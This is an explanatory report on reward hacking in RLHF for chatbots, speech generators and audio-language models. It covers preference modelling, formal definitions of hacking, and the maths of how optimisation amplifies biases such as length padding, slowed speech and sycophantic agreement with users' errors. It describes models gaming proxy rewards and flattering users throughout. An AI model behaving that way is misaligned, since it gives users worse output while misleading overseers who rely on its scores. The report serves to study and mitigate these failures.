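# Reward hacking and shortcut exploitation in RLHF across text and audio models

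## How human feedback trains text and audio models, and how the training can be gamed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that chatbot developers adopted the method partly because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Developers of speech generators and of models that answer questions about sound now use many of the same algorithms, but often replace human judgement with an automatic score.

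In either case, the score only approximates what people want, so a model can raise it without doing better work. A chatbot may give longer answers that are no more informative, and a synthetic voice may start speaking very slowly. Researchers disagree about how much these failures come from the labels used to build the score and how much from how strongly the model was optimized to raise it.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

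Training starts from a base policy, usually a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs $y$ for a given input $x$. Annotators then see two outputs for the same input and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also far longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

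A reward model $r(x,y)$ turns many such choices into a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ is the other. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score is meaningful only relative to another.

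The last step trains the policy $\pi$ to raise the score while staying near the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, uses KL divergence to measure how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the base policy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs that movement. Its inverse, $\eta = 1/\beta$, is a convenient measure of optimisation strength. When $\eta$ is near zero, the policy hardly moves, and as $\eta$ grows, the policy increasingly favours the highest-scoring outputs. Liu and colleagues note that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the base policy and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

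Several algorithms optimise this objective or something close to it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples outputs, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than a separate value model predicted. It also clips each update, which removes any further gain from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction (20%, say) in one step. Because the clip only limits single steps, many small steps can still take the model far from its starting point if the KL penalty, which limits the total distance, is weak.

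Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model, though it still needs a reward. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with positive advantage more probable. When all the outputs in a group score almost the same, dividing by the standard deviation can give trivial differences in reward as much influence on training as large ones. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a minimum for the standard deviation when they standardise their reward components, to avoid amplifying small variations.

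Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times the policy's change in log-probability. Best-of-N draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, so *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) classes it as a training-free strategy. Raising N optimises the reward harder.

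### Two families of audio model, and their rewards

Speech generators turn text into a voice, and many current ones are language models whose vocabulary includes codes for sound. A codec cuts the waveform into short frames and replaces each frame with a few discrete codes. The language model predicts the codes, and a decoder turns them back into sound. In the generator that Cai and colleagues built, one second of speech becomes about 21.5 frames of ten codes each. Music generators can work the same way. Since the output is a sequence of tokens, the algorithms above apply unchanged, but most rewards can score a sample only after the decoder has produced the audio.

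Audio-language models work in the other direction, taking a recording and a question and answering in text. An encoder extracts features from the sound, a projector maps them into a language model's input space, and the language model writes the answer. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these models from spoken language models, which reply in speech and so also need a generator.

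The rewards differ a good deal in how much human judgement they contain. *EmphTTS* (2026), a study of emphasis in synthetic speech, divides earlier work on generators into preference-based and automatic-reward approaches, and gives the cost of collecting preference data as the drawback of the first. On the preference side, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, had people choose between pairs of Korean speech clips, 200 pairs per training round, and trained on the choices with DPO. (Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech.)

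Some learned rewards reflect human judgement only indirectly. Cai and colleagues ran a blind listening study of six speech generators, ranked the systems, and placed real human recordings at the top. They then trained a critic on outputs from four of the systems to reproduce that order, so each clip's rank came from the system that made it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, used demonstrations. Healthcare professionals recorded speech as they would address an older person, and a reward model learned to score these recordings above neutral speech and machine speech, without anyone comparing outputs for quality. *EMORL-TTS* (2025) rewards a generator when an emotion classifier recognises the requested emotion in its output. People usually label the training data for such classifiers, so the reward reflects human judgement about which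 emotion a voice expresses, but not about whether the voice sounds good.

The most common automatic reward for speech generators comes from a speech recogniser, which transcribes the synthetic speech. The reward falls as the character or word error rate (CER or WER) rises. Another automatic reward is speaker similarity. A network turns the synthetic voice and a reference voice into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. Developers often combine the two rewards. Cai and colleagues weighted recognition accuracy at 70% and similarity at 30% in their first reinforcement learning stage.

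Audio-language models are usually rewarded for matching a known answer. Guo and colleagues tabulate the rewards of 15 training methods for models that reason about audio and reply in text. All 15 reward correct answers, 11 reward the right format, and fewer reward length, consistency or the quality of the reasoning. The table has no category for human preference. People may also have had little part in writing the known answers, since several of these projects had a language model write the questions and answer options from captions.

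| Reward | What produces the score | Human judgement in it |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | People choosing between outputs, directly or through a reward model | Yes, about quality |
| Critic fitted to listener rankings | Similarity to a human recording, in the order listeners gave to systems | Yes, about whole systems |
| Reward model fitted to expert recordings | Resemblance to the experts' delivery | Demonstrations, no comparisons of quality |
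| Emotion classifier | Recognition of the requested emotion | About the emotion only |
| CER or WER | Speech recogniser's transcript against the text | None about quality |
| Speaker similarity | Distance between voice vectors | None about quality |
| Answer match | Comparison with an answer key | Whatever went into the key |

The label RLHF does not reliably show what kind of reward a method uses. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, describe streamlining RLHF training, but their method uses a model to compute the reward from speech tokens. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) uses the same method with a recogniser-like model that predicts the text from the tokens, and adds a KL term to keep the generator close to its reference model. The optimisation closely resembles RLHF, but the main reward measures whether the words can be recovered from the tokens.

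### What counts as reward hacking

The score that training optimises, whether learned or automatic, is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people want, which researchers can only estimate. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

Padding is the standard text example. If annotators tend to prefer fuller answers, as in the Ramaphosa comparison, a reward model trained on their choices may reward length itself, and the policy can then raise its score by adding caveats and repetition. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, place verbosity in what they consider the most common class of reward hacking, the amplification of surface features that merely correlate with high scores. Padding can also occur without human labels. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model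 that answered with long lists of emotion words. The automatic metric ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and improved the chance of a match.

Han and colleagues found that a Cantonese speech model slowed down after training with GRPO. Their reward combined resemblance to healthcare professionals' delivery with an automatic pronunciation check. After training, the generated clips averaged 27.6 seconds, including 11.5 seconds of silence, while the professionals' recordings averaged 19.3 seconds, including 5.4 seconds of silence. Eight listeners aged 66 to 83 rated the generated clips 2.70 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the same model before reinforcement learning. The panel was small, but the confidence intervals are far apart, and the decline happened despite a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$.

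Formal definitions of reward hacking come in two kinds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of a pair of reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward a policy earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

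so that a change for the better by one measure is a change for the worse by the other. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe: no plan that it ranks higher is truly worse. A proxy that pays for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Unhackable proxies turn out to be very rare. If every policy is available, including those that act at random, the only ones are constant rewards and rewards that order all policies exactly as the true reward does.

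By this standard almost any reward model is hackable, but the definition does not determine whether a given training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines hacking as having occurred when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 and a policy trained without any penalty scored 9.16. This threshold is strict, so a policy that pads its answers without making them worse would not count as hacking.

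Overoptimisation is one of three related ideas that are easy to confuse with reward hacking. It occurs when true quality rises, peaks and then falls during training while the proxy reward keeps rising. Experiments with simulated judges have shown this pattern in text models. A policy slightly past its peak can still be better than the base policy, and a policy may hack its reward from the first step without ever having a peak.

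The idea of shortcut learning comes from work on classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them passes any test in which cows stand on grass, but fails when they stand on a beach. This differs from overfitting, where the rule already fails on new examples of the same kind. The paper treats reward hacking as related to shortcut learning, citing a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. The main difference is that a classifier depends on the inputs it is given, whereas a policy under training can itself produce whatever feature the reward model wrongly scores as quality. An audio-language model can also take a shortcut when its reward contains no error, by inferring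 the right answer from the wording of the question and ignoring the recording.

When a model is merely incompetent, its output and its score are both poor. Shin and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf generator, Llasa-1B, which had not learned enough Korean and got 10.45% of characters wrong as measured by a speech recogniser. They then trained the same architecture on Korean speech, which reduced the error to 2.90%, and applied GRPO with a reward built from recogniser measures. The error fell again, to 2.20%, the lowest of any system they tested. But the model's pitch flattened towards a monotone, and its rating in blind listening comparisons dropped from 1150 to 754, the lowest of any system that listeners rated. Identifying this as reward hacking requires both measurements, because the sign of hacking is a proxy score that improves while quality falls.

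Some failures are hard to classify as reward hacking. When Shin and colleagues added speaker similarity to the reward, similarity rose, but many utterances failed to end and the character error rate reached 42.63%. They suggest that the objective was partially "hacked". But character error carried half the weight in that reward, so the total reward may well have fallen, in which case unstable training would be a better description.

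### Four candidate causes

One possible cause is skewed labels. If annotators favour long answers, or if all the recordings labelled good are slow, then length or slowness predicts the label, and a reward model that fits the data accurately will score longer answers or slower recordings higher.

A reward may also omit something people value. Recognition error carries almost no information about rhythm, so a flat voice and a lively one can score the same. Rewarding low recognition error can even favour worse pacing. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* that generators tend to slow down during training because slow speech is recognised more accurately. They add a reward for staying near the typical length.

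A reward model learns from a limited range of examples, so it may also be badly wrong on unfamiliar outputs, even if its labels are unbiased. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes emotional speech generators that produced acoustic artefacts. The artefacts made the speech sound worse but raised its score from an emotion reward model, even though presumably no annotator had ever favoured them.

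The remaining candidate is excessive optimisation, through too small a $\beta$, too many steps or too large an N. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) reports a generator that gained reward by cutting its speech off early. Sharpening the reward distribution made this hacking considerably more likely, and the remedy included sharpening it gradually and controlling the learning rate.

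These causes can act together, and the symptom alone rarely identifies the cause. The slow Cantonese voice fits all four. Slow delivery may have set the professionals' recordings apart, which could have skewed the labels. Neither part of the reward explicitly limited duration. The reward model was trained on 89 pairs of recordings, which probably included nothing with so much silence. A larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop might have kept the clips near 20 seconds. Comparing the voice before and after training cannot distinguish these explanations, because training introduced the reward and full-strength optimisation together.

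Multiplying the training objective by $\eta$ leaves the best policy unchanged and gives $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, in which reward and optimisation strength appear only as a product. If the reward is true quality plus $b$ times length, the pull towards length is $\eta b$. A strong annotator preference for long answers ($b = 0.4$) with weak optimisation ($\eta = 1$) therefore produces the same pull as a slight preference ($b = 0.1$) with optimisation four times as strong ($\eta = 4$). The two policies would differ in how hard training had pushed them towards quality, but nobody can measure true quality directly.

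Training a second model helps identify the cause of a fault only if the two runs differ in one respect. Shin and colleagues conclude that the reward, not the optimiser, made their voice monotone, and the flattened pitch makes this plausible. But they compared GRPO, using automatic rewards and 1.6 million text prompts, with DPO, using a few hundred human choices, so the reward, the algorithm and the amount of training all differed. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by computing character error either on ordinary written Japanese or on kana, the script that spells out pronunciation, and converting both errors into rewards with the same formula. With the rest of the training held fixed, a difference between the resulting voices points to the reward, though that difference might not persist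 at another value of $\eta$.

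## What the mathematics says about biased labels and strong optimisation

In a mathematical model, a theorist can change the labels while holding optimisation strength fixed, or change optimisation strength while holding the labels fixed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They show when optimisation makes sycophancy more common and trace the cause to the people who labelled the data. Other theorists show that a policy can fail in much the same way even when the labels are unbiased. The rewards discussed below are models fitted to preferences, nearly always human preferences.

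### The best policy for a given reward

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. At optimisation strength $\eta$, the best policy is

$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\eta)}, \qquad Z_x(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[e^{\eta r(x,y)}\big]$$

To check this, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

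$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_x(\eta) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\eta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi_\eta$.

Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\eta$ is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one answer scores a point more than another, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of 2.7 at $\eta = 1$ and 148 at $\eta = 5$. An answer that the base policy never gives still has a probability of zero.

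Now let $g(x,y)$ measure some behaviour, for instance 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's error and 0 for one that corrects it. Its average under the new policy is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\eta r}$, divided by $Z_x(\eta)$. Subtracting the old average leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z_x(\eta)}$$

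This is the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues, who write $\beta$ where this report uses $\eta$. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\eta r}$ across the base policy's answers. The derivation works for any reward, including the recogniser scores that led speech generators to slow down.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, let $p$ be the share of base answers that agree with the error. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\eta r}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones. Then

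$$p_\eta - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\eta)}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p_\eta}{1-p_\eta} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1 + \eta r$, and the probability $p$ of an agreeing answer changes by roughly $\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$, where the mean reward gap $\Delta$ is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Weak optimisation therefore makes agreement more likely when $\Delta$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

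### A slight preference under growing pressure

Suppose 30% of a base policy's answers to a question agree with the user's error. Raters compare pairs containing one agreeing and one correcting answer, and choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$. For simplicity, let answers of the same kind have the same score, so that $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.49\eta}$.

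The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At $\eta = 1$ they rise to 0.70, so 41% of answers agree. At $\eta = 5$ they reach almost 5, so 83% agree. If raters are neutral, the gap is zero and agreement stays at 30% for every $\eta$.

As with length, a stronger bias can have the same effect as stronger optimisation. Raters who chose agreement in 92% of mixed pairs would produce the same 83% at $\eta = 1$.

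Shapira and colleagues point out that $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy is confident of the right answer, which they say effectively eliminates the amplification. This is true when optimisation is weak and the amplification is measured in percentage points. But under strong optimisation ($\eta = 5$) with the same raters, a base policy that agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing about 10% of the time.

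### When a few answers score very high

When optimisation is strong, the mean gap can wrongly predict whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose the starting rate is still 30% and every correcting answer scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 in 95% of cases and 4 in the other 5%. Agreeing answers then average only 0.2, so the mean gap predicts that agreement will fall. It does fall at $\eta = 0.5$, but it rises at $\eta = 1$.

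| Optimisation strength | Agreement if raters choose it in 62% of mixed pairs | Agreement if raters are neutral | Agreement if 5% of agreeing answers score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $\eta = 0.5$ | 35% | 30% | 26% |
| $\eta = 1$ | 41% | 30% | 37% |
| $\eta = 2$ | 53% | 30% | 90% |
| $\eta = 5$ | 83% | 30% | nearly 100% |

The high-scoring agreeing answers make up 1.5% of the base policy's answers and 27% of the optimised policy's at $\eta = 1$. The effect on agreement changes direction at about $\eta = 0.82$. In an appendix, Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a few correcting answers score very high and strong optimisation reduces agreement.

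If these scores accurately reflect raters' choices, raters prefer the correcting answer in about 70% of mixed pairs. Checking only that average would make the labels seem safe.

Such a reversal doesn't need anything as odd as a cluster of fours. If the scores of each kind of answer follow a bell curve, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_0$, then $m_a = e^{\eta\mu_a + \eta^2 s_a^2/2}$. The worse kind of answer, with the lower mean $\mu_1$ but the wider spread $s_1$, gains once

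$$\eta > \frac{2(\mu_0 - \mu_1)}{s_1^2 - s_0^2}$$

Real reward models can have this pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports reward-model scores for 10,000 responses from each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, so most of the highest-scoring responses may be incorrect.

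Best-of-N has a similar formula. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which happens with probability $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of base answers that score below it. Shapira and colleagues show that the behaviour changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Only the ranking of the answers matters here, so best-of-4 raises agreement to 76% in the 62% example and would do so even if raters had chosen agreement in only 51% of mixed pairs. This is partly because answers of the same kind all have the same score. When other qualities spread the scores out, a smaller bias changes the winner less often. In the example with rare fours, agreement drops to 7% at $N = 4$, returns to 30% by about $N = 24$ and reaches 62% at $N = 64$, by which point most samples contain a four.

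### How raters' choices become a reward gap

To connect the reward gap to the labels, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. It is the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer $y_1$ over a correcting answer $y_0$:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the data are unlimited, the fitted score difference for each pair equals the log-odds of the raters' choice. Averaging over mixed pairs gives $B(x) = \Delta(x)$, so under weak optimisation, $\Delta(x)$, a statistic of the raters' choices, determines whether sycophancy rises or falls.

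The statistic $B$ can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers endorse harmless errors, and raters prefer these to a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is about −0.09, because a 1% win rate has very large negative log-odds. Weak optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer in this case, but above roughly $\eta = 0.1$ the effect of the harmless errors is larger and agreement rises.

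People's choices need not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers with inconsistent preferences, where $B$ is 0.316 and yet the best-fitting reward has a mean gap of −0.066. They also prove a limit on the damage. If the choice probabilities on mixed pairs, both real and fitted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the fitted ones are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

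$$\Delta(x) \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a bias of 0.49 guarantees a positive gap if the average error is below 4.4 percentage points.

Balancing a dataset between opposing opinions does not remove this kind of bias, because $B(x)$ concerns agreement with whatever the user said. Raters can favour the answer that supports a claim when the user believes it and the one that rejects it when the user doubts it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like supportive answers or may share the user's mistake. Based on the second possibility, they conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they do not test this.

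### A test on public reward models

They measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user. The prompts came from a sycophancy benchmark built on factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

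Corrective answers had the higher mean score on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%. The larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones.

The researchers split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-$N$ to ordinary answers from a different model. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the others. A released PPO-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, measured over the full set of prompts.

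The experiment tests whether an average gap, measured on answers written to instructions, predicts what happens near the top of the ranking for another model's natural answers. It hardly tests the best-of-N formula, which is algebra. The prediction held, so the mean gap is more useful than the example with rare fours might suggest. The 30–40% figure is less secure, because the two instructions probably changed tone as well as content, and a reward model may score an encouraging or assertive style higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not control for length or sentiment. They also started from reward models that were already trained, so the experiment cannot show whether the tilt came from the raters or from the fitting.

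### Can optimisation create a bias?

Shapira and colleagues write that "optimization pressure can amplify but does not create these biases", and look for the source in the learned reward. The quoted claim holds in their model, because the policy does not become more sycophantic if agreement has no covariance with $e^{\eta r}$. They then attribute the reward's bias toward agreement to the raters, but that step assumes unlimited data.

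Finite data can tilt a reward even when raters are neutral. If raters judge 100 mixed pairs and are equally likely to choose either answer, the estimated log-odds has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$. A chance tilt of that size towards agreement would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 54% at $\eta = 5$. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.02, and a tilt of one standard error would raise the rate only to 32%. Agreement is common, and a reward model can pool evidence about it across many prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain a strong general tilt towards it and is much more likely to explain a tilt towards a rare kind of answer.

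A reward can also fail in a new setting. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious component. If the two are correlated in the preference data but not in deployment, optimisation can favour outputs with a high spurious component that users would reject, even if the raters judged every pair correctly. An appendix gives a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive in training.

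The base policy is another source of bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) compares the optimised policy's preferences with those implied by the reward model, and finds that the KL term carries over the base policy's imbalance. If the base policy gives two answers 99% and 1% of the time, and the reward is fitted to people who prefer the second in 60% of comparisons, the second answer's share rises to only 1.5% at $\eta = 1$. The paper calls the extreme case preference collapse, in which a minority opinion practically disappears from the policy's answers. This bias persists under weak optimisation but would shrink with stronger optimisation towards an accurate reward.

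Optimisation can amplify a behaviour from one base answer in a million to most answers. This happens once $\eta$ times its score advantage exceeds about 14. Tests of the base policy would probably have missed the behaviour, and it would look new to users.

Real training only approximates $\pi_\eta$. PPO and GRPO learn from the answers they sample, so they may miss rare high-scoring answers that the exact formula would favour. Their updates can also shift behaviour that the reward does not favour, because all answers share the same parameters. Shapira and colleagues accept that such approximations could alter the predicted effects. Their theorem shows that the tilt is in the reward, which is a weaker conclusion than that the raters caused it.

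### Unbiased labels, thinly spread

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies failures that come from chance alone. Each label is a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, so the raters have no systematic bias. But the dataset contains few comparisons for some answers, and chance can make those answers look better or worse than they are. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer looks good and the policy moves towards it. In Type II, a good answer looks bad and the policy moves away from it.

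Their example of Type I has three possible answers, all equally likely under the initial model. The dataset contains many comparisons involving the best answer and hardly any involving the worst. If the true rewards of the best and worst answers differ by one point, the worst still wins a single comparison between them 27% of the time. When it does, DPO raises its probability relative to the best answer. The DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as this relative probability rises, and no second comparison offsets the first, so changing $\beta$ does not stop DPO from pushing it higher.

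Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, for any dataset of two or more comparisons and any $\beta$, there are three-answer problems where DPO can earn over 0.15 less than the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The probability of this shortfall is at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%. This bound is the 27% chance that the worse answer wins a comparison, multiplied by $1/e$, which is roughly the chance that an answer expected once in a large dataset appears exactly once.

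In the Type II case, the initial model is already the best available policy. A good answer that has little coverage in the data loses its comparison, so training makes it less likely and the model ends up worse than it began. Performance falls by more than 0.1 with the same minimum probability. The proofs also cover several variants of DPO, including one with a stronger penalty than KL divergence.

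These are existence proofs about tiny problems, so they do not show how often a language model fails this way. Whether failure is guaranteed also depends on where the comparisons came from. Rashidinejad and Tian note that one of the methods can have better guarantees if the initial model generated the answers that people compared, but developers often reuse preference data from other models.

The problem in these examples is that the data include too few comparisons of some answers. Collecting more of those comparisons would help, but giving raters better instructions would not, because their preferences are not at fault.

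### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

Even a reward that is right on average can fail when it is used to select answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the answer with the highest score is likely to have been scored too highly. How much this matters depends on how common very large errors are.

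In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They prove that if $U$ is heavy-tailed under the base policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

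Their construction makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance that a base answer scores above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that scores above a million in one answer in 100,000 also gains at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, each policy would have a KL divergence of about 10. A heavy-tailed reward makes $Z_x(\eta)$ infinite for every $\eta$ above zero, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however large $\beta$ is.

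Such a policy differs from the base policy in so few answers that its true quality hardly changes, provided that $V$ is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training may never produce these policies, and a bounded reward rules them out.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the result reverses, and relaxing the penalty raises true quality without bound. Independence is a demanding condition, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality can still fail it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which such an error is large only for middling answers. Selecting for very high scores then selects middling answers with large positive errors, and true quality returns to its average.

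*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent result for best-of-N when true quality has a maximum. With independent Gaussian errors, increasing $N$ keeps improving quality towards that maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, quality levels off below it. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually falls back to the base policy's average. Gaussian errors that are largest for the worst answers can push quality below that average. Averaging over all answers can easily hide the problem, because at $N = 64$ half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores.

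Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails of two actual reward models are, one trained on human feedback and the other, Starling 7B, on AI feedback. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best ones they found were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of over 13 while adding less than 0.03 to the average reward. A search can miss better exploits, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns against relying on estimates of this kind. Still, Gui and colleagues reached a compatible result using public pools of 32 answers per prompt, scored by learned reward models and checked for correctness. They found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation, though pools of that size cannot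 show what happens at much larger $N$.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy-tailed rewards artificially to test their effect in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a reward model on human preferences, raised the absolute values of its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, and used the transformed scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. They used a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Quality rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with a Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalises making any single answer much more likely.

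The transformation leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so a change in ranking cannot explain the collapse. But it enormously increases high scores while $\beta$ stays at 1, which may strengthen the optimisation as well as make the tails heavier. GRPO would offset some of this increase because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues show that Best-of-N is less exposed because drawing $N$ answers limits how much more likely any one of them can become.

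Experiments with simulated judges have found that true quality falls under strong optimisation, which light-tailed errors alone would not explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so the features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

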